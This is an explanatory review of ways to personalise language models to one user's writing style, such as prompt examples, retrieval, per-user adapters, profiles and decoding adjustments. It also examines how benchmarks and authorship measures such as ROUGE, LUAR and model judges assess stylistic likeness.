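# Personalising language models with prompt examples or per-user parameters, and the cost of long prompts

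## Where can information about a user be put?

Personalising a language model means making what it writes fit one particular person. A language model is a program that continues text. Companies generally train one model and serve it to everybody, so its default prose isn't tailored to any one user. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe the goal as aligning the model with a single individual's preferences in content and style. Products already attempt this. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted some form of memory that carries over between sessions.

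Suppose a person wants a model to draft email replies in their own voice. They have 200 sent emails of about 300 tokens each, which makes 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 English words. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The emails show how the person greets people, how long their sentences are, and how they turn down invitations. The base model, which is the shared general model before any adaptation to this user, lacks this information. Something derived from the emails therefore has to enter the computation before the reply is complete. Where it enters largely determines how much computation each reply takes, and may also affect how closely the reply matches the person's writing.

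### How a model produces a reply

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the only possible first tokens of a reply are "Dear" with a score of 2, "Hi" with 1 and "Hello" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

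The symbol x stands for the request (here the incoming email and the instruction to answer it), y for the reply, and θ for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The probability of a whole reply, p_θ(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on x and the tokens before it.

Earlier text influences the scores through attention. In every layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all the tokens before it, converts the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. This is how a greeting in the fourteenth old email can affect the greeting in the new one. An earlier token's key and value don't depend on later tokens, so the model can store them in what is called the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

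The model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt and fills the cache. It can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In decoding, it produces the reply one token at a time, reading the cache and adding an entry to it for each new token. Sixty thousand tokens of old emails therefore delay the first word of the reply and add some work to every word after it.

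The emails also have to fit in the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GPT-3, the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had a context window of 2,048 tokens, and six of the 200 emails would have filled most of it. Many current models have room for all 200.

Fine-tuning puts information about a user in the model's parameters θ instead of in a longer prompt. It continues the model's training on a chosen set of texts, adjusting θ to make those texts more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so it requires storing a complete copy of the model for each user. For GPT-3, that would mean 175 billion numbers per person.

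An adapter avoids the need for a separate copy of the model for each user. Training changes only a small set of added parameters, which the provider attaches to the fixed base model when that user makes a request. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, put the usual size of these parameters at under 1% of the base model. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which adds a compact correction to some of the model's weight matrices.

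### The four places

Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, define personalisation as a function that takes a model and a user's documents and returns a personalised model. The function can either modify the parameters or alter the input. That division is sound but coarse. It does not separate a prompt that holds the emails themselves from one that holds a digest of them, and it leaves out methods that intervene while the reply is under way. With H for the user history (the 200 emails), Δ for a change to the parameters and C for some method of compression, there are four possibilities:

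- the prompt: p_θ(y | H, x)
- the parameters: p_(θ+Δ)(y | x)
- a compressed form of the history: p_θ(y | C(H), x)
- the decoding step: p_θ(y | x), with the scores or the internal activations altered during generation

The first place, the prompt, is the simplest. The user, or a program acting for them, pastes old emails in front of the request, and the model continues in the same style. Each email serves as an in-context example, a sample of the wanted behaviour. No parameters change, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge that the model already has from its original training. This method works with any model that accepts text, including one that the user can reach only through a company's website. However, *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) observes that user histories are often longer than a model can take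 in, and that long inputs are expensive even when they fit. It therefore uses retrieval, in which a search program picks out the few items of H that look most relevant to each request, and only those go into the prompt.

In the second formula, H no longer appears to the right of the bar because the emails were used earlier to compute Δ. The prompt contains only the request. This method requires access to the model's parameters, which a text prompt does not. A new email also has no effect until somebody recomputes Δ.

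Compression keeps the information on the input side but makes it smaller. C(H) may be a user profile, a short written summary such as "opens with Hi, seldom uses exclamation marks, signs off with an initial". It may be a handful of soft tokens, which are vectors fed to the model in place of word vectors and need not correspond to any word. Or it may be the KV cache of the 200 emails with most of the entries removed. The user can read and correct a written summary, but Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* that it risks losing information. This risk seems especially serious for style, because a summary can hold only the habits that a person or model has been able to put into words.

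The fourth place is the decoding step. In the example above, adding 2 to the score of "Hi" raises its probability from 0.24 to about 0.71 without changing the model. In practice, a method has to derive such adjustments from the user's material. Liu and colleagues describe one method, CoS, which compares the model's output probabilities with and without a short user profile in the prompt, then amplifies the difference. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, also adjust decoding, but only after training on the user's own data. They report an average gain of 10.57% in ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, across five writing tasks. In both cases, the information about the user comes from a profile or a set of trained parameters, and the decoding step controls how strongly it affects the output. A steering vector,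 a direction added to the model's internal activations, also needs such a source.

The places where user information can be put overlap. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced a method that trains a short run of artificial keys and values and puts them at the start of the sequence, where later tokens attend to them as they would to the keys and values of real words. A prefix can therefore be classed as a set of trained parameters or, because of where it acts, as a very short prompt. Surveys also draw the lines differently. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) separates prompting, encoding, parameters and agents, while *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) groups prompting with decoding methods because both leave the model's parameters unchanged.

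For somebody choosing between these methods, when the computation happens probably matters more than what the method is called. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) separate the computation that a provider does once for everybody, once per user, and at every request. Examples in the prompt need almost no upfront computation for each user but give the slowest responses, while a trained adapter needs a lot of upfront computation for each user but gives fast responses. They propose a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. It reads a user's texts and produces the adapter directly, without a training run for that user, so most of the computation is done once for everybody. These rankings are for mobile phones, where training an adapter isn't feasible. A data centre has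 more computing capacity, but also more users.

In 2020 Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task such as translation from examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them. It sometimes matched the best fine-tuned models but often fell well short. The examples demonstrated tasks and did not describe users. A year later, Li and Liang suggested giving each user a separate prefix, trained only on that user's data, so that a provider could add or remove a user by adding or removing a prefix. They did not test this idea, and their experiments covered only turning data tables into sentences and summarising news articles. UserAdapter, which Liu and colleagues date to the same year, did train one prefix per user.

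In 2023 Salemi and colleagues introduced LaMP, a common benchmark for personalisation. They considered fine-tuning a model for each user but chose to prompt a shared one, because separate models for millions of people would take too much computation and storage. In 2024 Tan and colleagues instead gave each user a separate LoRA adapter. They tested this on the 100 users with the longest histories, who provide the most data for training an adapter.

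### Style, preferences and facts

People use the word "personalisation" for at least three things, and the 200 emails contain traces of all of them. Suppose a colleague asks whether the person can meet on Thursday. Opening the reply with "Hi" and keeping it to three short sentences is habitual style. Wanting an assistant never to accept a meeting without checking first is a preference, which the person can state. The person's being in Lisbon on Thursday is a fact, needed for this reply but probably not for the next one.

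The three kinds of information change at different speeds, which affects where to put them. A single event, such as a trip to Lisbon, doesn't justify training an adapter. Style is a better candidate for storage, assuming, as *POPI* (2025) does, that what a system learns about the user is fairly stable over time and doesn't depend on the next request. The system can then learn it once and reuse it many times. Augenstein and colleagues want long-term traits in the parameters, partly to keep the prompt free for immediate needs. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, recommends much the same split, with prompts for immediate context and training for whatever lasts.

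The assumption is only roughly true of style. Augenstein and colleagues themselves give the example of a user who writes to friends in a regional vernacular and to colleagues in formal English. A single stored average of that user's email styles might suit neither group. A retrieval system could pick old emails to the same recipient, while an adapter would have to learn the difference from the emails themselves.

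Preferences are also difficult because what people say they want can differ from what their behaviour suggests. Ziems and colleagues describe a student who keeps asking for direct answers when hints would help them learn better. Imitating someone's writing style mostly avoids this problem, because the target is how they actually write. What follows is mainly about habitual style, and covers preferences and facts where a method or test mixes them with style.

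Such mixing is common. One of the seven LaMP tasks asks which of two papers a researcher will cite, while another asks for a tweet in the user's style, so a better score on the first doesn't show that a model has captured the user's voice. Mixing also happens within a single reply. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) points out that personalisation is usually a layer added to an ordinary task, and that some tokens carry much more of it than others. In the answer to the colleague, for example, "Lisbon" is a fact from the calendar, while "Hi" reflects the user's habits.

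A personal style also differs from an instruction about style. An instruction such as "Be concise" explicitly names one property, and any user could give it. The features that make 200 emails recognisable as one person's are mostly implicit, and the person may not be able to describe them. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for working from writing samples in *Catch Me If You Can?*. In their view, the few settings some products offer for tone or formality can rarely capture how an individual writes.

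Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, turn the contrast into a formula. They treat the personal element as a residual, the gap between what this user would write and what the base model would write for the same request under the same instruction. Their training score for a text y is

log p(y | x, u) − log p_θ(y | x)

where the first term comes from the model personalised for user u, and x includes any instruction about style. The score is high for text that the personalised model finds much more likely than the base model does. If the instruction is "be concise", both models write briefly, the brevity cancels out, and what remains is closer to the person.

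The style a user asks for can conflict with the user's own style. Song and colleagues tested several personalisation methods under four instructions (warm, critical, concise and elaborative) and found that an explicit instruction could override the user's own traits, a failure they call personalisation collapse. The warm and critical instructions weakened personalisation most. Under "concise", some scores rose, including that of a model with no personalisation, which went from 0.426 to 0.441 in word overlap on the task of writing titles for research papers. That model wasn't imitating anyone, so its score probably rose because titles are short anyway. Emails are not, so a person whose 200 emails ramble may well be asking for two incompatible things if they want replies that are both concise and in their own voice.

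## How is likeness to a person's style measured?

The person with 200 sent emails can test a method by hiding one of them. They give the model the other 199 and the message that the hidden email answered, then compare the model's reply with the hidden email. Much of the evidence on personalised writing comes from some version of this test. The comparison is difficult because a draft can resemble the real email in content, wording or voice, and people can easily mistake a score that measures one of these for a measure of another.

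### Benchmarks and word overlap

Three of the seven tasks in LaMP ask for a label, such as the star rating a customer will give a product. The other four ask for text: a news headline, the title of a research paper, the subject line of an email, and a paraphrase of a tweet. These texts are very short, so they can show little of a person's style. Salemi and colleagues report averages of about 7 tokens for a subject line, 10 for a headline and 17 for a tweet.

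*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses longer texts. Its four tasks are completing an email from its subject and opening, and writing a paper's abstract, a product review and a Reddit post. The average target length ranges from about 93 tokens for emails to about 300 for reviews.

Both email tasks use a private collection, which limits who can run them. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) omits LaMP's email task because the data aren't public, and *Less Is Personal* (2026) also reports only the other six tasks. A method's average LaMP score may therefore not include any emails.

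Both benchmarks score generated text with ROUGE, which counts the words that a draft shares with the text the person really wrote (the reference). The usual form of ROUGE-1 is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the draft + words in the reference)

ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the person's real reply was "Hi Ana, no luck Thursday, in Lisbon. Friday work?", which has nine words. Two drafts score as follows:

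| Draft | Words | Shared words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear Ana, I regret that I will be in Lisbon on Thursday. Would Friday work?" | 15 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "Hi Ana, away then, sorry. Next day any good?" | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Anyone who knew the sender would pick the second draft, but the first gets more than twice its ROUGE-1 score, mostly because it names the same city and days. Style affects the score, since "Hi" counts as a match, but only as one word among nine. LongLaMP also reports METEOR, which counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. This allows more variation in wording but doesn't measure a person's style any better.

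The published scores show that a gain in ROUGE can come from something other than style. On LaMP's email subject task, a fine-tuned model scored 0.379 in ROUGE-1 with no example in the prompt, 0.473 with a random example from all users, and 0.486 with a random example from the same user. Choosing the example from the user's own emails therefore added only 0.013. Retrieving the user's most relevant email raised the score to 0.586, perhaps because emails in one thread tend to have the same subject line.

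Something similar may have happened in LongLaMP's email task. Retrieved emails raised the ROUGE-1 score of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, from 0.177 to 0.349, and its ROUGE-L score from 0.111 to 0.299. When ROUGE-L is this close to ROUGE-1, most of the shared words are in the same order, which suggests that the model copied whole stretches of text such as signatures, which are personal but hardly what people mean by writing style.

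### Measures from authorship analysis

Authorship verification asks whether the same person wrote two texts. One traditional method counts function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "would", which have a grammatical role and appear whatever the topic. A program records how often each of, say, 60 such words occurs in each text. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of frequencies, treated as vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if the texts have none of the words in common. The method takes little computation and is easy to inspect. However, all writers of English use "the" a great deal, so any two texts of reasonable length get a high score. Short texts are also difficult to compare, because a 300-token email contains many of the 60 words once or not at all.

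Neural networks can learn which features to compare. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained the network that later papers call LUAR. It takes up to 16 short excerpts by one author and turns them into an embedding, here a vector of 512 numbers. Each training batch holds two collections of excerpts from each of 128 authors. For a collection i and its partner j by the same author, training maximises

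log [ exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ]

where each z is an embedding scaled to length 1, so that z_i · z_j is a cosine similarity, and τ is a constant set to 0.01. The expression in brackets is a softmax. It is close to 1 when the partner is much more similar to i than any of the 254 collections by other people. Training on a million Reddit users in this way requires no definition of style, because the network can use whatever separates authors.

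Topic helps distinguish authors, since somebody who always posts about gardening is easy to find. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) tested how much LUAR depends on topic by hiding all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training texts, which removed nearly half of all tokens. Networks trained on the remaining words were only slightly worse at finding texts by the same author, and hiding nouns alone sometimes improved performance. The embeddings therefore seem to capture mostly style and some topic.

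Even so, a shared topic between the draft and the reference can distort the test. In the large imitation study by Wang and colleagues, which used its own verification models, about 85% of emails generated without any sample of the author's writing still passed as the author's.

These networks also work less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. Rivera Soto and colleagues ranked candidates by similarity and checked whether the right author was among the top eight. On Amazon reviews, it was 69% of the time with the Reddit-trained network and 83% with one trained on Amazon reviews. On Reddit, the Amazon-trained network succeeded 24% of the time and the Reddit-trained one 66%. They did not test emails. A raw LUAR score of 0.6, for example, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical scores for texts by the same author and for texts by different authors in the same kind of writing.

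### Model judges and human readers

A language model can also judge likeness, for example by comparing a draft with samples of the person's writing and saying whether one person could have written both. This is quick and the model can explain its answer, but that answer depends on which features it picks out of the samples.

The most direct check is to ask people in a blind pairwise comparison. A reader sees some of the author's genuine emails and two drafts in random order, without knowing which method produced which, and chooses the draft that sounds more like the author. If the methods are equally good, each should win about half the time. With 100 independent comparisons, chance alone can easily put a method's share of wins between 40% and 60%, so detecting a small difference takes many more comparisons.

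The wording of the question also matters, because readers asked which draft they prefer may choose the better prose rather than the closer likeness. A colleague who has received the person's emails for years would be a better judge than a stranger who has only the samples. Tests with human readers are slow and expensive. The later evidence on author-specific fine-tuning includes a blind reader study, but Wang and colleagues ran no large-scale human evaluation, and PersonalBench, the most direct comparison of the automatic measures, used no human readers.

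### PersonalBench

In *PERSONALBENCH* (August 2026), Sawant applied function-word counts, a model judge and LUAR to the same generated texts. Sawant's workshop paper from April 2026, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, has the same design and main scores, so the two papers are versions of one study and aren't independent evidence.

Sawant chose 50 bloggers with at least 200 posts each to draw samples from and at least 50 more to test on. A language model summarised five of each blogger's test posts in one or two neutral sentences. Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, then wrote a new post from each summary in four ways, which makes 50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 texts. It worked with

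- no information about the author
- five of the author's posts and an instruction to match their style
- a written user profile, which the model had made from up to ten posts
- some of the author's posts, posts by three other people to avoid imitating, and figures such as average sentence length.

Using neutral summaries as prompts mattered because the opening sentence of the real post gave away some of the author's voice. When Sawant used that sentence as the prompt instead, the judge attributed 50% of the texts written with no author information to the author, compared with 22% when the prompt was a summary.

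| Text compared with the author's writing | LUAR | Traits matched | Judged same author | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no author information | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Generated, five example posts | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Generated, written profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Generated, contrast with other authors | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| Real posts by the same author (ceiling) | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
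| Real posts by other authors (floor) | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

The figures are from the August paper, except for the ceiling and floor for function words, which come from the April one.

Every method scores below the floor on LUAR. Taken at face value, this means a stranger's blog resembles the author's writing more than any of the imitations do. The four methods' scores are also within 0.024 of each other, and each has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the methods can't be ranked firmly. Sawant repeated the test with a second model, GLM-4 32B, on ten authors. The scores varied more, from 0.417 to 0.576, but all were below the floor.

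The function-word scores are of little use. The ceiling and the floor are only 0.047 apart, and text that the model wrote without any information about the author scores almost exactly the same as the author's own posts. Sawant attributes this to language models using function words in average proportions whatever the prompt contains.

The written profile wins most clearly on the judge's "traits matched" score, probably because of how the judge's questions were made. The judge model, GLM-4, read ten posts by each author, picked five traits of style and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Qwen also read posts by the same author, wrote a profile of much the same kind of traits under eight headings from tone to quirks, and then followed that profile when it wrote. Both models picked out habits that are easy to put into words, so the profile gave Qwen something close to the answers in advance.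 Real authors don't follow such a description, and may use a habit in one post but not in the next. Their own posts matched only 0.427 of the traits, against 0.542 for the imitations made from profiles.

The judge also found 0.390 of an author's traits in other people's posts, barely fewer than in the author's own. When Sawant had the judge pick traits three times for each of ten authors, the lists had a mean Jaccard similarity (the number of traits on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.22, which for two lists of five means fewer than two traits in common. The same-author question separates authors from strangers better, but the judge still recognised only 30% of an author's genuine posts, and it attributed 7% of strangers' posts to the author.

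The same circularity can arise more directly. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rates open-ended texts from 1 to 5 using the same user profile from which the method under test generates an adapter. Circularity can't fully explain the method's results, because it also beat a rival that had the profile in its prompt. But these profiles describe demographics and personality, and a text can suit such a description without sounding like the person.

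Across the 1,000 texts, the three measures are almost uncorrelated. The correlation is 0.013 between LUAR and the trait score, 0.026 between LUAR and function words, and 0.067 between the trait score and function words. Sawant concludes that they measure different things. That may be true, but noise also pulls correlations towards zero, and the trait score is very noisy because it is based on five unstable yes-or-no questions. Either way, a high trait score from the judge is no reason to expect a high LUAR score.

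### Telling authors apart without sounding like them

Two further results from PersonalBench, both AUCs, look contradictory. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The AUC of 0.918 comes from comparing generated texts with each other. Texts written for the same blogger had an average LUAR similarity of 0.932, and texts for different bloggers 0.858, so LUAR similarity could usually be used to identify which texts belonged together. The AUC of 0.632 comes from comparing generated texts with real posts. Their average similarity was 0.497 to posts by the blogger the model was supposed to imitate and 0.459 to posts by somebody else. (The discussion section of the August paper gives 0.664 for this AUC, without explaining the difference.) Real posts, in groups of five, reach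 0.96. Qwen therefore wrote in recognisably different ways for Ana and for Ben, but the text for Ana was only slightly closer to Ana's real writing than to Ben's.

Even the 0.918 may overstate how much the style changed. All four methods worked from the same five summaries for each blogger, so texts for the same blogger also shared topics. If the texts Qwen wrote without any author information separated by blogger almost as well, topic would be the more likely explanation.

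A more serious objection is that LUAR learned from human writing, so its low scores might reflect machine authorship more than a failure to match Ana's style. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, trained a network of the LUAR type only on human authors. They then gave it ten short documents by a language model and had it find more by the same model among human texts. Some of the test documents were Amazon reviews that models had been told to write in a particular reviewer's style. Counting only settings with at most 1% false alarms, the network scored 0.958 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Embeddings of this kind can therefore detect machine authorship even when the model has been told to imitate someone.

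PersonalBench's own figures support this. Texts by Qwen and GLM-4 had a LUAR similarity of 0.753 to each other, about as high as the similarity between two sets of posts by the same human blogger, even though different companies built the two models.

Sawant replies that a pure machine detector would not separate target authors with an AUC of 0.918, give graded similarities between models, or detect differences between methods within GLM-4's output. These points show that LUAR measures more than machine origin, but not how much of the distance below the floor is due to the absence of the author's style. The August paper also acknowledges that format differences between organic blog posts and texts written from summaries may widen the gap.

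Comparing machine text only with other machine text can reduce this problem. The traits common to all of Qwen's prose should lower its similarity to Ana's and Ben's writing about equally, so subtracting one score from the other should mostly cancel their effect. For real posts, the difference between the right author and a wrong one is 0.756 − 0.626 = 0.130. For generated posts it is 0.497 − 0.459 = 0.038, about 30% as large. This is a rough estimate, because the 0.497 appears to average all four methods, including the one with no author information, and because topic contributes to both differences. It still supports the conclusion that these prompts captured only a small part of each author's style, but not the stronger claim that the imitations were less like the author than a stranger's writing is.

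The objection matters most when researchers use LUAR to compare prompting with fine-tuning. Training on 200 human emails could make a model's prose less machine-like in general, which would raise its LUAR score even if it had learned nothing specific to the sender. Comparing it with a second adapter trained on a stranger's emails would show how much of the gain was specific to the sender.

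## How do examples in a prompt carry a style, and how many help?

Old emails in a prompt affect a reply through attention, so if most of them open with "Hi", the reply probably will too. Sentence length, punctuation and sign-offs carry over in much the same way. One theory describes this as Bayesian inference, with each email as evidence about who is writing. Most systems insert only a few of the 200 emails, so a program has to choose which ones. It can also add other material, such as a description of the person's style.

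### From the request to the prompt

Suppose a colleague writes, "Are you free to meet on Thursday?" The program needs a search query. The reply doesn't exist yet, so the query has to come from the request, and it is usually the text of the incoming message. The program then ranks the 200 old emails by how well they match the query.

BM25, a standard ranking formula, counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. In an old email of average length, a query word that occurs f times adds

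ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

to the score. N is the number of emails, n is the number that contain the word, and 2.2 and 1.2 reflect a common choice of settings. If 10 of the 200 emails contain "Thursday", a single occurrence adds 2.95. If 195 contain "to", a single occurrence adds 0.03. A second "Thursday" in the same email raises that word's contribution by only 38%, and a longer email scores less for the same words.

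BM25 would probably miss an email that says "could we talk next week?", because it shares no important word with the query, but embeddings can find it. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) follows the LongLaMP benchmark in using Contriever, a network that turns each token into a vector. The program averages the vectors for each text, takes the dot product of each old text's average with the query's, and keeps the k texts with the highest scores. With k = 4 and 300 tokens per email, the model reads 1,200 tokens of old emails, or 2% of the history.

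The program then puts the four emails into a template, adds the incoming message and an instruction, and sends the result to the model. LongLaMP's instruction for reviews is little more than "Following the given patterns". Both ranking methods select old emails on the same subject, and no step selects for style, so the examples may be emails to a friend when the new one is to a client.

### What each kind of material adds

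Patel and colleagues compared several prompts on the three public LongLaMP tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. These are the ROUGE-L scores for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Material in the prompt | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.203 | 0.138 | 0.126 |
| Four random texts by the user | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.129 |
| Four retrieved texts | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.143 |
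| Written profile made from those four texts | 0.247 | 0.165 | 0.143 |
| Four retrieved texts, with an instruction to work out the style first | 0.273 | 0.186 | 0.164 |
| The same, then two revisions guided by the profile | 0.264 | 0.185 | 0.160 |

Across all models, tasks and word-overlap measures, random texts by the user beat no texts in 21 of 27 comparisons, and retrieved texts beat random ones in all 27. Shared topics could explain much of the advantage of retrieved texts over random ones. A model judge also rated the style of the output written with retrieved texts higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale. A program can instead use the user's most recent emails, which is a simple way to keep up with changes in how they write.

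To make a user profile, the model filled in a form covering 28 aspects of style, such as hedging, punctuation and how the writer ends a text, and quoted evidence from the four texts. The profiles were often accurate. One researcher's profile gave an average sentence length of 24 words, and the researcher's next abstract averaged 25.5. But the profile also included a rule to avoid the first person, and that abstract contained "we propose". A profile turns habits from a few texts into rules, but people don't follow their habits that strictly.

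Text written from the profile alone scored below text from the two strongest prompts in all 27 comparisons. Patel and colleagues conclude that a profile can't replace the samples. Their results support this for the best prompts, but the comparison with plain retrieval depends on the model. On ROUGE-L and METEOR, the profile alone did worse than plain retrieval on every task with Grok-4.1-Fast, and about as well or better with the other two models.

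Combining the profile with the samples and revising twice beat plain retrieval by 10.2% on average. A single prompt without a profile achieved most of that gain, and with DeepSeek it usually scored higher than the combined method. The prompt asked the model to silently identify the author's habits, write a draft and check it against the samples. For better email drafts, it therefore probably makes sense to improve the instruction before building a profile.

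Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, tested when a short profile is enough. Theirs took up about 250 tokens and held a summary of preferences, a few examples and some rules. They compared it with BM25 retrieval on one model with about 7 billion parameters and 200 users per task:

| Material in the prompt | News categories (accuracy, higher is better) | Star ratings (mean error, lower is better) |
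|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 0.500 |
| Another user's profile | 0.665 | 0.565 |
| The user's profile | 0.745 | 0.455 |
| Five retrieved items | 0.765 | 0.285 |
| Twenty retrieved items | 0.790 | 0.250 |
| The full history, about 18,800 tokens | 0.715 | 0.280 |

The difference between the profile and five retrieved items was not statistically significant on news categories, but retrieval did much better on ratings. A rule about which stories a person files under politics can be stated in a sentence, but it's hard to describe exactly how disappointed that person must be to give three stars instead of four. Neither task involves writing in the user's style. Style seems closer to ratings because it is largely a matter of degree, which would favour showing the model real emails.

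A program can also measure the user's writing and put the results in the prompt. *Improving RAG for Personalization with Author Features and Contrastive Examples* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2025) added such measurements to retrieved texts on three LaMP tasks. Lists of the user's ten most frequent words or grammatical patterns generally helped. Numbers, such as an average sentiment score or the percentage of adjectives, helped less or made the output worse. Models tended to exaggerate them, writing gushing text when the average sentiment was only mildly positive.

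Yazan and colleagues also tried contrasting examples, texts by the writers least similar to the user, to show the model what sets the user apart. These improved the score by at least 1% on every task. The best combinations of features and contrasting examples raised ROUGE-1 from 0.437 to 0.501 for tweets, from 0.214 to 0.228 for headlines and from 0.475 to 0.483 for paper titles. A list of someone's favourite words gives the model words likely to appear in the reference, so ROUGE could rise even if the output sounds no more like the user. In PersonalBench, a prompt with contrasting posts scored slightly higher with the model judge than five plain examples, but slightly lower on LUAR.

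### Which part of the history does the work

Each old email has two parts, the message the person received and the reply they wrote. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) separated the equivalent parts in LaMP, such as a news article and the headline its editor gave it. It then recombined them, for example by pairing the user's own headlines with articles from other users' histories. Most of the tests fine-tuned Flan-T5-base, a small model, with inputs of up to 512 tokens.

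The user's own writing accounted for nearly all of the benefit. On paper titles, the score was 0.421 when the prompt contained random papers by the user with their correct abstracts, and 0.428 when those abstracts were replaced with ones from other people's papers. Leaving out the inputs worked as well or better on most tasks, partly because it made room for more of the user's text. Star ratings were the exception, because a rating is not informative without the review it belongs to.

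Similar topics were not enough either. Retrieving the most similar item from a pool of many users' histories helped on two of six tasks and hurt on four, while retrieving it from the user's own history helped on nearly all of them. The person with 200 emails could try pasting in only their replies, without the messages they answered. These results suggest that this would save tokens and lose little, though a 250-million-parameter model writing headlines is very different from a current model writing emails.

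### "Catch Me If You Can?"

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of imitation from examples. It covers 400 ordinary authors, of whom 150 wrote emails at the energy company Enron, 100 wrote blogs, 100 posted on Reddit and 50 were journalists. GPT-4.1 summarised the content of each of about 40,000 real texts. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, then wrote a new text from each summary and five random samples by the same author. Four of the models also wrote texts from the summaries alone.

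Wang and colleagues measured the results in four ways:

- Attribution: a trained network names the five most likely authors, and the text passes if the right one is among them.
- Verification: another network compares the text with the real one and decides whether one person wrote both.
- Style distance: a program measures how far the text's word categories, grammar and punctuation are from the author's usual values.
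- AI detection: GPTZero, a commercial detector, classifies the text as human or machine-written.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the stronger models in the test, had these pass rates:

| Kind of text | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples | Attribution, real texts | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples | Classified as human, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% | 86% | 96% | 54% |
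| News | 88% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 97% | 20% |
| Reddit posts | 19% | 36% | 90% | 53% | 66% | 21% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% | 10% | 21% | 19% |

Samples helped on every kind of text and reduced the style distance from the author's writing. Attribution is more informative than verification here, because most emails and news articles passed verification without any samples, and because the scores of real texts give attribution a ceiling to compare against. Five samples closed about 60% of the gap in attribution scores between prompts with no samples and real texts for emails and news, but only a third for blogs and a quarter for Reddit posts.

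Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the texts. News articles and work emails follow conventions, so a model that has learned those conventions can already reproduce part of an author's style. Emails also have greetings and signatures that a model can copy exactly. Blogs and forum posts vary more, both between authors and within one author's work, and models tend to replace that variation with an average tone. The Enron emails are office correspondence, so results for messages to friends may be closer to those for blogs.

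In a follow-up with three of the models, Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the target text, much as a retrieval system does. For emails, attribution fell from 69% to 36% and verification from 95% to 81%. They suggest that samples on one topic show too little of an author's range. Retrieval brought gains in LongLaMP, but these were in word overlap, so the two results may not conflict. The drop may not reflect a large loss of style, because the attribution networks use content as well as style, and the share of emails closer to the right author's measured style than to other authors' barely changed, from 72% to 70%. A mix of similar and varied emails would be a reasonable hedge.

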